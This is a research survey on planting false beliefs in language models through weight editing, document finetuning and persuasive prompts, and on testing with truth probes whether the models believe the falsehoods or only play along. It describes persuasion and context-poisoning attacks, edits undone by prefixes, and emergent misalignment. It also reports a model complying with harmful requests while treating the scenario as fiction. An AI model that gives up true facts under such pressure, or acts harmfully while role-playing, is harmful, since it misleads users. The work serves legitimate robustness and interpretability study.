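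Cohen and colleagues dropped every edit that hadn't worked, so their scores measure what follows from a successful edit but not how often edits succeed. The filtering also means that each method was tested on a somewhat different set of questions. On recent facts with GPT-2 XL, only 29% of the test questions survived the filters. Huang and colleagues scored every requested edit, which is probably one reason ROME got 58% on aliases in their test and at least 87% in the original one. They also made hundreds of edits to the same model, which may have contributed to the difference.

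### Connected knowledge or separate associations?

These failures show that models don't work out most related facts afresh from the edited one each time they answer. A model probably read in many separate sentences that Harry Potter went to Hogwarts, that he was in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts. It had no need to derive any of these facts from the others, so changing one doesn't automatically change the rest. The failures don't establish the stronger claim that models store facts as separate associations, each tied to its own cue, and have no connected picture of the world.

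ROME's low scores on ripple-effect benchmarks are good evidence that its edits are shallow, but much weaker evidence about how models store what they know. They don't show that the facts are unconnected. Models do combine facts that they learned separately, and the neurons that Yang and colleagues found for the middle step suggest that models sometimes do this internally, without writing the step down. GradSim suggests that related facts often share weights. A targeted edit changes a value in one or a few layers, which may have quite different effects from learning the same fact from thousands of varied sentences. The reversal curse is better evidence about how models store facts, since it also affects facts learned in ordinary training.

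These studies tested targeted edits, finetuning on the edited sentence, and prompts that openly supply the new fact. None of them ran RippleEdits or MQuAKE on facts installed by SDF or by a prompt designed to deceive. Slocum and colleagues instead used their own questions about causal implications and rough estimates, and SDF and persuasive system prompts both did well on them. Sutradhar and Roger used similar questions. These results can't be compared with the scores above because the facts, models and standards all differ.

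If the benchmarks were run on SDF, a model could pass a ripple test by remembering a sentence from its training documents, which are supposed to state what follows from the false fact. JNO's scores already have a version of this problem. To find out whether the model works out consequences for itself, researchers would have to keep some consequences out of every document and test only those. For prompts, they would have to replace "Imagine that" with a claim that the fact is true and check whether the model still answers as though it were true.

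## Does the false belief survive contradiction, and does it outlast the prompt?

A model can correctly infer the consequences of a false fact and still drop the fact as soon as someone objects. Researchers call a belief robust if it persists, but the word covers several separate abilities. Suppose a user has persuaded a model that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The user might then say that every biography gives French, a search tool might fetch an article about the French language that never mentions Darrieux, or the user might start a new conversation. The false belief could survive any one of these events and not the others.

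A false fact edited into the weights carries over to a new conversation because the model still uses the edited weights. A false fact given in a prompt, however convincing, affects the model only while the prompt is in its context.

Objections and unrelated text are another matter. Either can weaken a belief from either route, and only experiments can tell us how much.

### Talking a model out of what it knows

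Most persuasion experiments start with a fact the model already knows and measure how often false arguments displace it. The results show both how well an attack through the prompt works and how firmly the model holds its genuine knowledge, which is the standard for judging an implanted fact.

In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced a design that later studies followed. They took 1,500 easy questions from public datasets, such as who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale, and had GPT-4 write arguments for a wrong answer (Noah instead of Jonah). Each conversation opened by stating the falsehood without support. Up to three more messages then repeated it or supported it with made-up evidence, claimed credentials or an appeal to emotion.

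After four turns, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama-2-7B on 78.2%. Made-up evidence was the most effective strategy in 15 of 20 comparisons, and repetition alone was never the most effective. These models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the experimental design.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) ran the test in both directions, using harder questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of professional and academic knowledge. They followed a model's first answer with three messages, which argued for a plausible wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

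| Model | Right at the start (%) | Right answers lost to misleading messages (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 51.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1 | 71.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0 | 67.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 89.7 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |

Misleading messages cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.9% to 27.3%. Some of the right answers it gave up may have been guesses, since it initially got little more than half of the questions right. In the last two columns, Llama-3.1-8B accepted false corrections almost as often as true ones, so it seems to have deferred to whatever it was reading. Its acceptance of a false claim is weak evidence of a new belief, because the next message could replace that claim just as easily. GPT-4o was better at telling true corrections from false ones.

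Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, which removes many of the guesses. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini kept 84.0% of its right answers through four turns, Llama 3.3-70B kept 45.3% and Llama 3.2-3B kept 4.3%. Right answers to medical research questions were less stable, and GPT-4o-mini kept only 42.9% of them. Model size did not reliably predict stability, since Qwen 2.5-7B kept more of its right answers on general knowledge than Llama 3.3-70B, which is ten times larger.

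Asking the models to state their confidence with each answer lowered their resistance to persuasion in two thirds of the combinations of model and dataset. For example, when the persuader posed as GPT-4o-mini's supervisor, asking for confidence reduced the share of general-knowledge answers the model kept from 82.5% to 40.2%.

The figure for Llama 3.3-70B is especially useful because Slocum and colleagues used the same model for their main experiments. Their SDF versions mostly kept an implanted falsehood through a four-turn debate, while the ordinary model gave up more than half of its true answers in four turns of persuasion. The two experiments used different arguments and scoring, so we can't conclude that the implanted facts were firmer than real ones, but the results make it hard to call the implanted facts unusually fragile.

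### When a changed answer isn't a changed belief

In one of the published conversations, GPT-4o-mini is asked whether the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story. The dataset's answer is yes. The persuader poses as a film historian and then as other experts, who all stress that the film is fiction, and the model eventually changes its answer to no. But its replies still include the correct fact that the film drew on the life of a man who lived in a Paris airport. The model's account of what happened has hardly changed, so the new answer mostly reflects a stricter reading of "based on".

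In other cases, a persuaded answer depends on the wording of the question. Ju and colleagues tested persuasion on CounterFact, the dataset that contains the Darrieux example, and asked the listener both the original question and paraphrases of it. Persuasion succeeded clearly less often on the paraphrases for every model, even though the persuasive message was still in the context. This is a little surprising, because attention can draw on a sentence in the prompt whatever the wording of the question. Perhaps some of the successes came from copying a phrase that fitted the original question. Persuasion left most neighbouring facts unchanged, which many targeted edits fail to do.

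How a model responds to objections also depends on its training, not only on the particular fact. In cases where models had earlier given way, a system prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to maintain correct answers raised its resistance from 60.1% to 95.0%, and finetuning it to recognise persuasive tactics raised resistance to 98.6%. Similar finetuning barely helped Llama 3.3-70B.

Training of this kind could also make a model reject true corrections, so Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of both refusing bad arguments and accepting good ones. On questions about safety, its accuracy after misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. A model trained this way would probably hold a prompted false belief longer under push-back, or perhaps never adopt it. Training with Sutradhar and Roger's special tag also changes how firmly a model holds prompted facts.

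### Pressure without evidence

The persuaders in these experiments offered at least the appearance of evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established truths without offering any evidence about them. The truths included that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

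The user pressured each model by following a branching script. In some branches, the user established that the two were friends or partners, and then that friends must trust each other. In others, the user raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, got the model to concede a little, and then applied that concession to the fact. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner were among the models that accepted Barcelona as Spain's capital after an appeal to friendship.

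The researchers found conversations that persuaded models to give up the tested facts, although some newer models held out longer and rejected arguments that had worked on their predecessors. They conclude that the models don't hold these facts as core beliefs, meaning commitments that a thinker keeps even when they can't answer an objection.

This standard is strict, because a model counted as giving way even if it only suspended judgement openly. GPT-4o, for instance, only called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landings were fake. The published conversations were also chosen to show paths that worked, so we can't tell from them how often a typical conversation would succeed. But if a model can abandon 2 + 2 = 4 under enough pressure, we can't call an implanted fact shallow merely because some conversation dislodges it. We need to compare it with real facts that the model holds with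 similar confidence, under the same pressure.

### Context that accumulates

Text can shift a model's answers even if it contains no argument addressed to the model. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again. In some runs, another model debated them or tried to persuade them for ten rounds. In others, they read up to 80,000 words by political thinkers or did their own research online.

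The researchers measured actions as well as statements. A model might say whether it supports a policy, for example, and separately choose between tools in a task where each choice implies a position. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and whether to comply with unsafe requests, while the reading concerned political questions. These are the shares of answers and actions that changed:

| Model | Statements after debate (%) | Actions after debate (%) | Statements after reading (%) | Actions after reading (%) |
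|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

One-sided persuasion moved GPT-5 even further, changing 72.7% of its statements. Among the models that did the reading, Grok 4 changed the most statements (27.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the most actions (25.6%). When the researchers varied the length of the persuasion for GPT-5 and Claude, the models' statements changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

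The models' actions changed too, so they weren't simply agreeing with the other speaker, and the reading runs had no other speaker. However, the questions have no agreed answers, and reconsidering a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument isn't necessarily a fault. A model that changes its view on gun control after reading a book might still reject the claim that Darrieux grew up speaking English. The experiment is better evidence that long contexts can shift a model's outlook than that they can make it believe a particular false fact.

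### What the model can still read during a belief check

Models often voice agreement with a user, so Xu and colleagues didn't judge belief from the replies in the conversation. Instead, they used what they called an implicit belief check. After each turn, they asked the original multiple-choice question again, with the conversation still in the model's context, and then deleted that question and its answer from the history.

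| Experiment | Still in the context when the model answers | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The persuasive conversation so far | Earlier checks |
| Tan and colleagues | The persuasive conversation so far | Earlier checks |
| Huang, Kwak and An | The persuasive messages so far | Earlier checks |
| Ju and colleagues | The persuader's message | Nothing |
| Geng and colleagues | The debate, persuasion, reading or research | Nothing |

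The entry for Huang, Kwak and An needs explaining because their paper describes the check in two ways. In the methods section, only the check is left out of the history, but an appendix describes asking the question again "without persuasion context". The second description can't be right for the main results. Without the persuasion, the model would have the same weights and the same prompt as at the start, so it should give the same answer, apart from small computational variations. Yet Llama 3.2-3B gave up more than 95% of its correct answers on general knowledge, so the persuasion must still have been in the prompt.

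All of these experiments therefore measure how a model answers while the false claim or argument is in its context. This is reasonable to measure, since an attacker may need only one wrong answer. But a changed answer on an implicit check doesn't mean the model has learned anything it will keep.

### Saved memories

Some assistants now save notes from one conversation and put them into the context of later ones. If an assistant saves a note that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the falsehood can return in a later, unrelated conversation. Geng and colleagues mention this kind of memory as a reason to worry about accumulating context, but their experiments don't test it.

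A saved note lets the text persist without changing the model. The weights still produce "French", so deleting the note restores the old answer. But the note differs from the conversation that produced it, because it records the conclusion without the argument. Leaving out the argument may give the model less to contradict, but also less support for the claim.

The wording of the note probably matters too. "The user believes that Darrieux spoke English" gives the model a reason to go along with one person, while "Darrieux's mother tongue was English" states a fact. Slocum and colleagues found that the same false story influenced a model more when it appeared as a search result than when it appeared in a system prompt, so the label on a saved memory might also matter. The effect would last longer if a developer later trained the model on the conversation, since the falsehood could then enter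 the weights.

### Strings chosen by an algorithm

Even if an optimised string very reliably makes the model produce "English" after Darrieux's name, this is no evidence that the model believes English is her language, because the search that found the string selected for exactly that output.

To show that an optimised string produces a belief, researchers would have to test it on questions not used in the search. With the string in place, the model should call her mother tongue Germanic, accept the false statement when acting as a fact-checker, and stand by it when a user objects. Slocum and colleagues left optimised strings out of their comparison, and their results for persuasive prompts don't settle how strings would do on these tests. A string could easily be better than an argument at forcing one answer but worse at producing the others.

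*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses optimised strings to recover facts. The researchers trained a small Llama model to stop answering questions about certain subjects, then searched for strings that made it answer again. They collected 50 questions that the model refused without the string and answered correctly with it. In these cases, the string brought out knowledge still in the weights rather than installing anything new.

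### A few words that undo an edit

Edits to the weights persist when the context is empty, but new text can still cancel their effects. The main experiment in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* put a short prefix before the sentence used for each edit. For an edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the prefix might be a Wikipedia summary of the French language, the word "French" repeated several times, or the question "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" None of these prefixes is evidence against the edited claim.

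The paper calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain sentence and returns to the original answer after the prefix. These are the rates of return on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for facts from CounterFact:

| Method | Summary of the old answer (%) | Old answer repeated (%) | Question about the old fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
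| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| Finetuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |

All four methods scored perfectly on efficacy for these facts. AlphaEdit did worst with the first two kinds of prefix, but the ranking varies by model. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the Wikipedia summary restored the old answer in 74.2% of MEMIT cases and 72.6% of AlphaEdit cases.

These figures come from facts chosen because a prefix had already undone at least one method's edit, so the rate among ordinary edits could be much lower. The researchers selected facts that the unedited model knew, edited each one with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, and kept it only if a prefix brought back the original answer. AlphaEdit was not used in the selection, so its 72.5% does show that a prefix that undoes one method's edit will often undo another's.

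A useful comparison would be how often a similar prefix dislodges a fact the model learned in ordinary training. If a summary of the English language made an unedited model say that Darrieux spoke English, the fragility of edited facts would look less exceptional. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary facts do sometimes give way to nearby text, since a false sentence about one person also disturbed the unedited GPT-J's answers about others. However, that experiment used different prefixes and a looser measure.

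### Early layers and late attention heads

The researchers traced the reversions by running an edited model twice, once with the plain sentence and once with the prefix. They then copied activations from the prefixed run into the plain run, one layer and one token at a time. If a copied activation changed the answer, it carried some of the prefix's effect.

One of the two places that mattered was the last token of the subject's name, where copying activations in the early layers made the new answer less likely. The prefix evidently interferes with the model's retrieval of "English" at Darrieux's name, but it doesn't make "French" the more likely answer there, since "French" remained less likely than "English" at that token throughout the early layers.

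This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that text placed before a prompt can change the key vector at the name, which makes the edit less effective at producing the new answer.

The original answer takes over later, at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention is split among many units called heads, each of which copies its own selection of information between tokens. In the later layers, a few heads add the original answer to the residual stream at this position. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, switching off the most prominent of these heads lowered the average probability of the original answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%.

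So the heads contribute to the reversion, but the original answer was still ahead without them. The researchers also split each head's output into simpler components using a standard decomposition of its output matrix. A small share of the components accounted for much of the signal for the original answer, and removing those components had a similar but smaller effect.

They interpret this as original knowledge stored in the late heads. More simply, at least some of the effect may come from the heads copying the old answer from the prefix. The repeated word and the question both contain that answer, and a Wikipedia summary usually will. A head that copied "French" from the prefix would produce the same reading as one that recalled it. A prefix that pointed towards France without naming the language would help separate the two explanations. If copying is the cause, the prompt has overridden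 the edit, and the result is weaker evidence that the original fact survived inside the model.

Either way, this weakness differs from being changed by an argument, because an edited model can revert after a word appears several times in its context, even if nobody challenges the false fact. SDF models also lost much of their false belief when a search result contradicted it, but that result stated the truth. The closest equivalent test for an SDF model would be a search result about French that never mentions Darrieux.

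### Defending a belief that no text supplied

A model can hold on to a false belief under contradiction without any change to its weights. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) changed a model's internal activations during a single run and left the weights and the prompt's text unaltered. The resulting false belief was about what the user had asked for, not about the world.

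A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would reason about quarks and write a haiku about a quark. When told to quote the request, it would quote a request for a haiku about a quark. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters quoted the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Warnings hardly helped, and even when the prompt repeated the real topic, the models wrote about that topic alone in fewer than 5% of runs.

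After a warning, the models sometimes explained the conflict away in their reasoning by blaming the user. In one case, the model reasoned that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. Ou counted these stories in one model and found them in 29% of the warned runs, more often when the warning named the true topic. In other cases, the model simply asserted the false request.

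This belief holds up very well against push-back but exists only within one run, so how long a belief lasts and how well it resists contradiction are separate matters. One likely reason for the resistance is that the altered activations remain available to attention while the model writes, so they compete with the warning. The changed weights of an SDF model also keep acting at every step. A falsehood in a system prompt stays available too, but as a sentence that the model can identify as the source of the claim and set aside.

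## Does the model represent the false fact as true, or play along?

Whether a model drops a prompted falsehood under pressure or keeps defending it, it may never have believed it, because it could be playing a part. Suppose a model is playing a biographer who thinks Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking English. It would answer rephrased questions with "English", call her mother tongue a Germanic language, leave English lessons out of her rehearsal schedule and argue with anyone who objected. If it plays the part consistently, it will pass every behavioural test of belief, whether or not it represents the false fact as true.

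A model can pass the direct questions that Wang and colleagues used to measure belief by role-playing. Llama 3.3 70B did badly on most of these questions when its system prompt merely stated that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. (The sugar helps preserve it.) When instructed to pretend this was true, the model scored 100% on every measure. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also gave the true fact, or warned that recent finetuning had taught the model something false. A model following an instruction to pretend doesn't believe that honey spoils, so a perfect score on these tests can't establish belief.

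One reply is that nobody tells an SDF model to pretend, so a test that can be fooled on purpose may still work on it. A result from Slocum and colleagues gives this some support. When they trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend, the model stopped pretending once the instruction was removed. But models sometimes take a plain statement of an implausible fact as a cue to play along, and training on thousands of documents about an absurd world might teach a similar habit without any explicit cue. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this problem with their own method. They don't claim that their model believes tagged statements about its own situation, because it would behave the same way if it were only playing along.

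### Making the pretence costly

People usually stop pretending when the pretence is about to hurt someone, so harmful falsehoods, such as the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, could help test whether a model is playing along. Developers train chat models to avoid harm, so a model that is only playing along should stop when a user is about to drink undiluted bleach. A model that believed the claim would recommend bleach as readily as it recommends a real sports drink.

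No method did well on this test with Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction to pretend produced the dangerous advice about 20% of the time, and training on documents produced it less often. However, the training used only 10,000 documents, a quarter of the number in Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, and the trained model also did badly on ordinary open-ended questions about bleach. It probably hadn't learned the falsehood well enough for the harm test to be very informative.

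The proposal is sensible, but both refusal and compliance are hard to interpret. A model may refuse because its safety training covers anything to do with drinking bleach, whatever it believes about electrolytes. Models that are pretending also sometimes carry out harmful acts. For example, DeepSeek's R1 complied with harmful requests in a scenario written about another company's model, even while its reasoning described the setting as fictional.

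A better version would use a falsehood that is harmless on its own and dangerous only when combined with something else. Researchers could teach a model that a common plastic melts only above 600°C, then ask whether lining a fireplace with that plastic is safe. A refusal would then be less likely to be reflexive. They would also need to ask about a material that really resists heat, and ask the same questions of a model they had told to pretend.

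### A direction for factual answers

The alternative is to examine the model's internal representations. Ordinary truth probes classify plausible false facts as true under both prompting and SDF, but this is evidence of belief only if the probes measure what the model takes to be true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that they do in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

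They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and a set of yes/no questions with settled answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question followed by "Yes", and again followed by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a truth probe on these activations, which gives each answer a score $\phi$ for how far it lies along a single direction. To summarise how well the direction separates the answers to a set of questions, they computed a margin:

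$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the wrong one scores -2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become -1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual overall.

After a user announced that it was opposite day and two sample questions followed with false answers, the margin turned negative, meaning that wrong answers to new science questions scored higher than right ones. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction apparently tracked which answer the context called for, which in an ordinary chat is also the true answer. The negative margin doesn't show that Gemma had come to believe that sound travels through space.

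Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction, adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and still labelling each answer by whether it was actually true. The new direction had to separate true answers from false ones with or without the opposite-day game, and they used it for the rest of their experiments.

### What a conversation does to the reading

The improved direction still reversed over two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness with a user. In the other, it begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers pasted both conversations into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written them, then measured the margin for general questions and for questions on the topic of the conversation.

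The margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same pattern:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation (%) | Correct after the consciousness conversation (%) | Correct after the chakras conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | Not applicable |
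| Chakras | 77.8 | Not applicable | 0 |

The chakra questions are better evidence because "Do you experience qualia?" has no settled answer. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in much the same way. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. In these tests, a user asked for a story and the context then contained one, about either a civilisation living inside the sun or a language model that gains consciousness. The margin hardly moved after the sun story and moved somewhat more after the language model story.

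### Deep change or good acting?

These results support two opposite conclusions about prompted beliefs. One is that a conversation changes something deeper in a model than its surface answers. The direction had passed the opposite-day test, so simply reversing the expected answer shouldn't flip it, yet a few turns of conversation about chakras did. The weak effect of stories also fits this interpretation, because reading fiction doesn't usually change what people believe.

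Lampinen and colleagues favour the other interpretation, that the direction tracks what fits the role the model is currently playing. They replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, they ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user mentions an evaluation and the chatbot criticises its earlier replies. This undid part of the reversal, but it also unexpectedly lowered the margin for general questions.

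Beliefs that change with every speaker are hard to take seriously as beliefs. The probe may instead be detecting something like "true according to whoever is talking", which a model could use to predict what each speaker will say next. There was already a hint of this in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), which reports that a probe could predict from the activations at a question whether Alpaca, an early chat model, was about to answer truthfully.

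If that is right, a truth probe may classify a prompted falsehood as true only because the model has identified the role the prompt calls for. The same doubt applies to SDF, because training on documents could change which character the model plays by default, and the probe would then classify that character's opinions as true.

### Probes that see past the role

The role-play interpretation would be stronger if a better probe could still detect the model's usual belief. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such a probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play fifteen characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant.

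A probe could separate the true and false answers just by detecting the system prompt, since every false answer came from a character. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, they gave the model a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed and the correct answer broke. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two possible answers were "[11]" and "(13)".

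The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
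|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score in the final column is expected because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. The persona tests are more informative, and the probe scored at least 0.900 on both of them in all three models. A model can evidently play a flat-earther while its activations still distinguish claims the ordinary assistant would accept from those it would reject.

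The final column matters for prompted facts because repeating a falsehood stated in a system prompt is also a way of complying with the prompt. A probe that doesn't separate truth from compliance will therefore tend to classify the prompted falsehood as true. Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on plain true and false statements, much like the probe in the first row, so this problem may partly explain its good results for prompting. SDF facts are less affected because no instruction is present when the model answers.

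Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on deliberately wrong answers, and its direction still reversed, so a worse probe doesn't seem to explain why their result differs from that of von Klinski and colleagues. The length of the context may explain it. Von Klinski and colleagues asked single questions after a short system prompt and left long conversations to later work. Perhaps the model's usual belief remains readable when it has only just taken up a role, and becomes harder to find after several turns.

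### When does an internal state count as a belief?

So far, "belief" has meant whatever the tests measure, but that definition is little help when two probes disagree. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a representation as a belief, and a representation can meet each to a different degree.

Accuracy means that the readings should be right about things the model ought to know. Implanted facts are deliberately false, so here the criterion applies only to other facts, which the same probe should still read correctly after a false prompt or false training. In Gemma, the probe read general facts correctly after the long conversations but not on opposite day.

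Coherence means that a probe's readings should agree across rewordings, negations and combinations. If "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" reads as true, "Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" should read as false. But in earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut one kind of probe's accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Slocum and colleagues used probes to test part of this coherence, both for false facts given in a prompt and for those edited into the weights.

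Uniformity means that one method of decoding should work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model uses a different code for some topics if it stores truth along the same line but flips the direction for them. In the chakras conversation, Gemma may have come to represent the claims about chakras as true, or it may still have represented them as false and reversed how it encodes "true" and "false" for that topic. The margin would be negative in either case.

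Deciding between these requires the fourth criterion, use, which means that the model should rely on the representation when it produces its answer. The way to check is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Lampinen and colleagues tried something close to this. They fitted another direction just before the answer and pushed the activations along it. With no conversation in the context, the push made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more inclined to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as it had before. So for chakras, at least, the code itself seems to have changed. (This was a different direction from the one behind the margins, which they measured after the answer was already in place, so the margins' own causal role remains untested.)

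Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also be stable over time, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it. A falsehood that lasts only as long as its prompt could therefore still be a belief. But they suggest that some beliefs should survive new information within a single conversation, and a reading that changes with each speaker doesn't meet even this weaker standard.

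### How training on falsehoods moves the readings

Training a model on a false fact can also make a probe worse at separating ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods. Before training, a simple truth probe on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave ordinary truths an average probability 0.88 higher than ordinary falsehoods. The gap was 0.78 after SDF on false baking advice, and 0.67 after SDF on the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Fitting a new probe to the trained model didn't restore the gap. Sutradhar and Roger saw a similar loss of distinction between true and false in their SDF models, which judged invented things to be real.

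Any large change in the type of training text, not just false content, may disturb the readings. Training on neutral dialogue left the gap at 0.88, but training on mathematical reasoning cut it to 0.75, about as much as the false documents did on average. Among related statements, those that the probe had initially rated very likely or very unlikely moved more than those in the middle. Unrelated statements showed no such trend.

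Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, followed the change as it happened. They continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 simple facts, and varied the share of texts that gave a false version. They defined belief as a preference between two answers to a question $x$:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

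If $y^+$ is "cheetah" and $y^-$ is "tiger", a positive value means that the model favours "cheetah" as the fastest animal. When a tenth of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to about 30% when half were false and to over 55% when nine tenths or more were. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models were mostly switching from the true answer to the false one, not just becoming unsure. Their answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change.

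To see where this happened, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. "Cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until layer 26 of 36. Copying activations from the original model into the trained one at the end of the question restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best in late layers.

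Churina and colleagues conclude that training had overwritten the facts. But a model that retrieves "cheetah" and then replaces it with the answer it has learned to give would also show a late reversal, and that is closer to playing along. The copying experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because late activations at the end of a question already contain most of the original model's answer. The models also gave the false answer less consistently in Russian than in English, the language they had been trained in, and their Russian answers were more often unclear, which suggests that the change is tied partly to the wording. Because $\Delta LL$ measures only which answer the model prefers, it would look the same whether the model believed the false answer or had only learned to give it.

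### One set of claims, several ways of instilling them

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers made Llama 3.3 70B take on fifteen historical characters, including Darwin, through system prompts, biographical examples in the context, or training. They then applied truth probes to falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light, and to falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

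System prompts and examples produced convincing characters but changed the readings little. Falsehoods that the character accepted scored only slightly higher than other falsehoods. Ordinary finetuning on 300 answers in character changed the readings little more than prompting did. A longer procedure changed them more. It trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook, then on the character's reflections about itself.

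The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it hostile or deceptive in general. Here, the model was trained to give bad medical advice. The shifts below are on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged (%) | Reasons from the claim (%) |
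|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its behavioural scores cover a different set of claims and its shift comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. But the first two rows use the same characters and claims, and they show that changing the weights doesn't by itself change what the model represents as true. This agrees with the poor results for AlphaEdit and with the importance of varied data in SDF. In the second row, the longer training made the model defend most of the character's claims, but the probe reading moved only about an eighth of the way from "false" to "true".

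Across individual statements, there was a real but weak relationship between a claim's probe score and whether the model defended it. The model defended about 7% of claims with low scores and 27% of those with high ones. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test SDF, so their results don't show where it would fall in the table.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would implant the same falsehoods in the same model, once through the prompt and once by editing the weights. It would also need a model told to pretend, to show what playing along looks like on every measure, and real facts the model learned in ordinary training, to show what belief looks like.

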